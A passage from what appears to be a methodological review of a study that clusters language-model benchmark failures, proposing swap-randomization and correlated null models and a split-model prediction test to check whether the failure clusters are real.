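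The second is to preserve difficulty with swaps, as Gionis and colleagues did. A swap requires two tasks and two models, where the first model failed only the first task and the second failed only the second. Exchanging these results makes each model fail the other task, so every task and every model keeps its number of failures. The evaluator should swap only recorded results and leave the gaps where they are. Attempts that find no valid swap must still count as steps, because otherwise some tables would come up more often than others.

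Gionis and colleagues used k-means to cluster each data set and 100 randomized versions of it. For records of university courses, the real clusters were far tighter than the randomized ones. For supermarket purchases, they were hardly tighter, with p-values of 0.10 for ten clusters and 0.18 for twenty. The same test on the clusters in *FailureScope* could give either result.

*Alice and the Caterpillar* (2025) describes a stricter method that exchanges entries only between rows, or between columns, with the same total. For test results, this also preserves how often models of a given strength fail tasks of a given difficulty.

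Even the stricter swaps leave one rival explanation. Related models tend to fail the same tasks, which could make the real data look more clustered than the swapped data even if skills vary smoothly. To test whether the clusters are separate, the evaluator could adapt the null model Hennig and Lin used for the financial survey. Each simulated task would receive 18 correlated, normally distributed numbers, one per model, and a model would fail the task if its number fell below a cutoff set to match its real failure rate. The correlations would reproduce shared difficulty and the similarity between related models, without any separate groups. If the real tasks still looked more clustered than the simulated ones, that would be much better evidence for distinct failure modes.

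The third analysis requires new tasks and a rule for assigning them to the old clusters. Matching tasks to the clusters' names is a poor rule. GPT-5.4-nano checked ten tasks from each cluster in an earlier, 15-cluster version and judged that only 54.7% fitted their cluster's name. Using a task's text may not work either, since the text had so little influence on the clustering.

A better rule would use some models to sort the tasks and the others to test the sorting. The evaluator could run nine models on each new task, assign the task to the cluster whose pattern of results it matches best, and predict how the other nine will do. Related models should stay in the same half. The taxonomy passes if these predictions are more accurate than those based only on how many of the first nine models failed the task.

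The release includes 1,203 generated tasks, of which 1,098 target 15 of the clusters, but the appendices give no failure rates for these tasks. They would be a convenient first trial, but a language model wrote them to fit the clusters, so tasks from benchmarks not used in the study would provide a stronger test.
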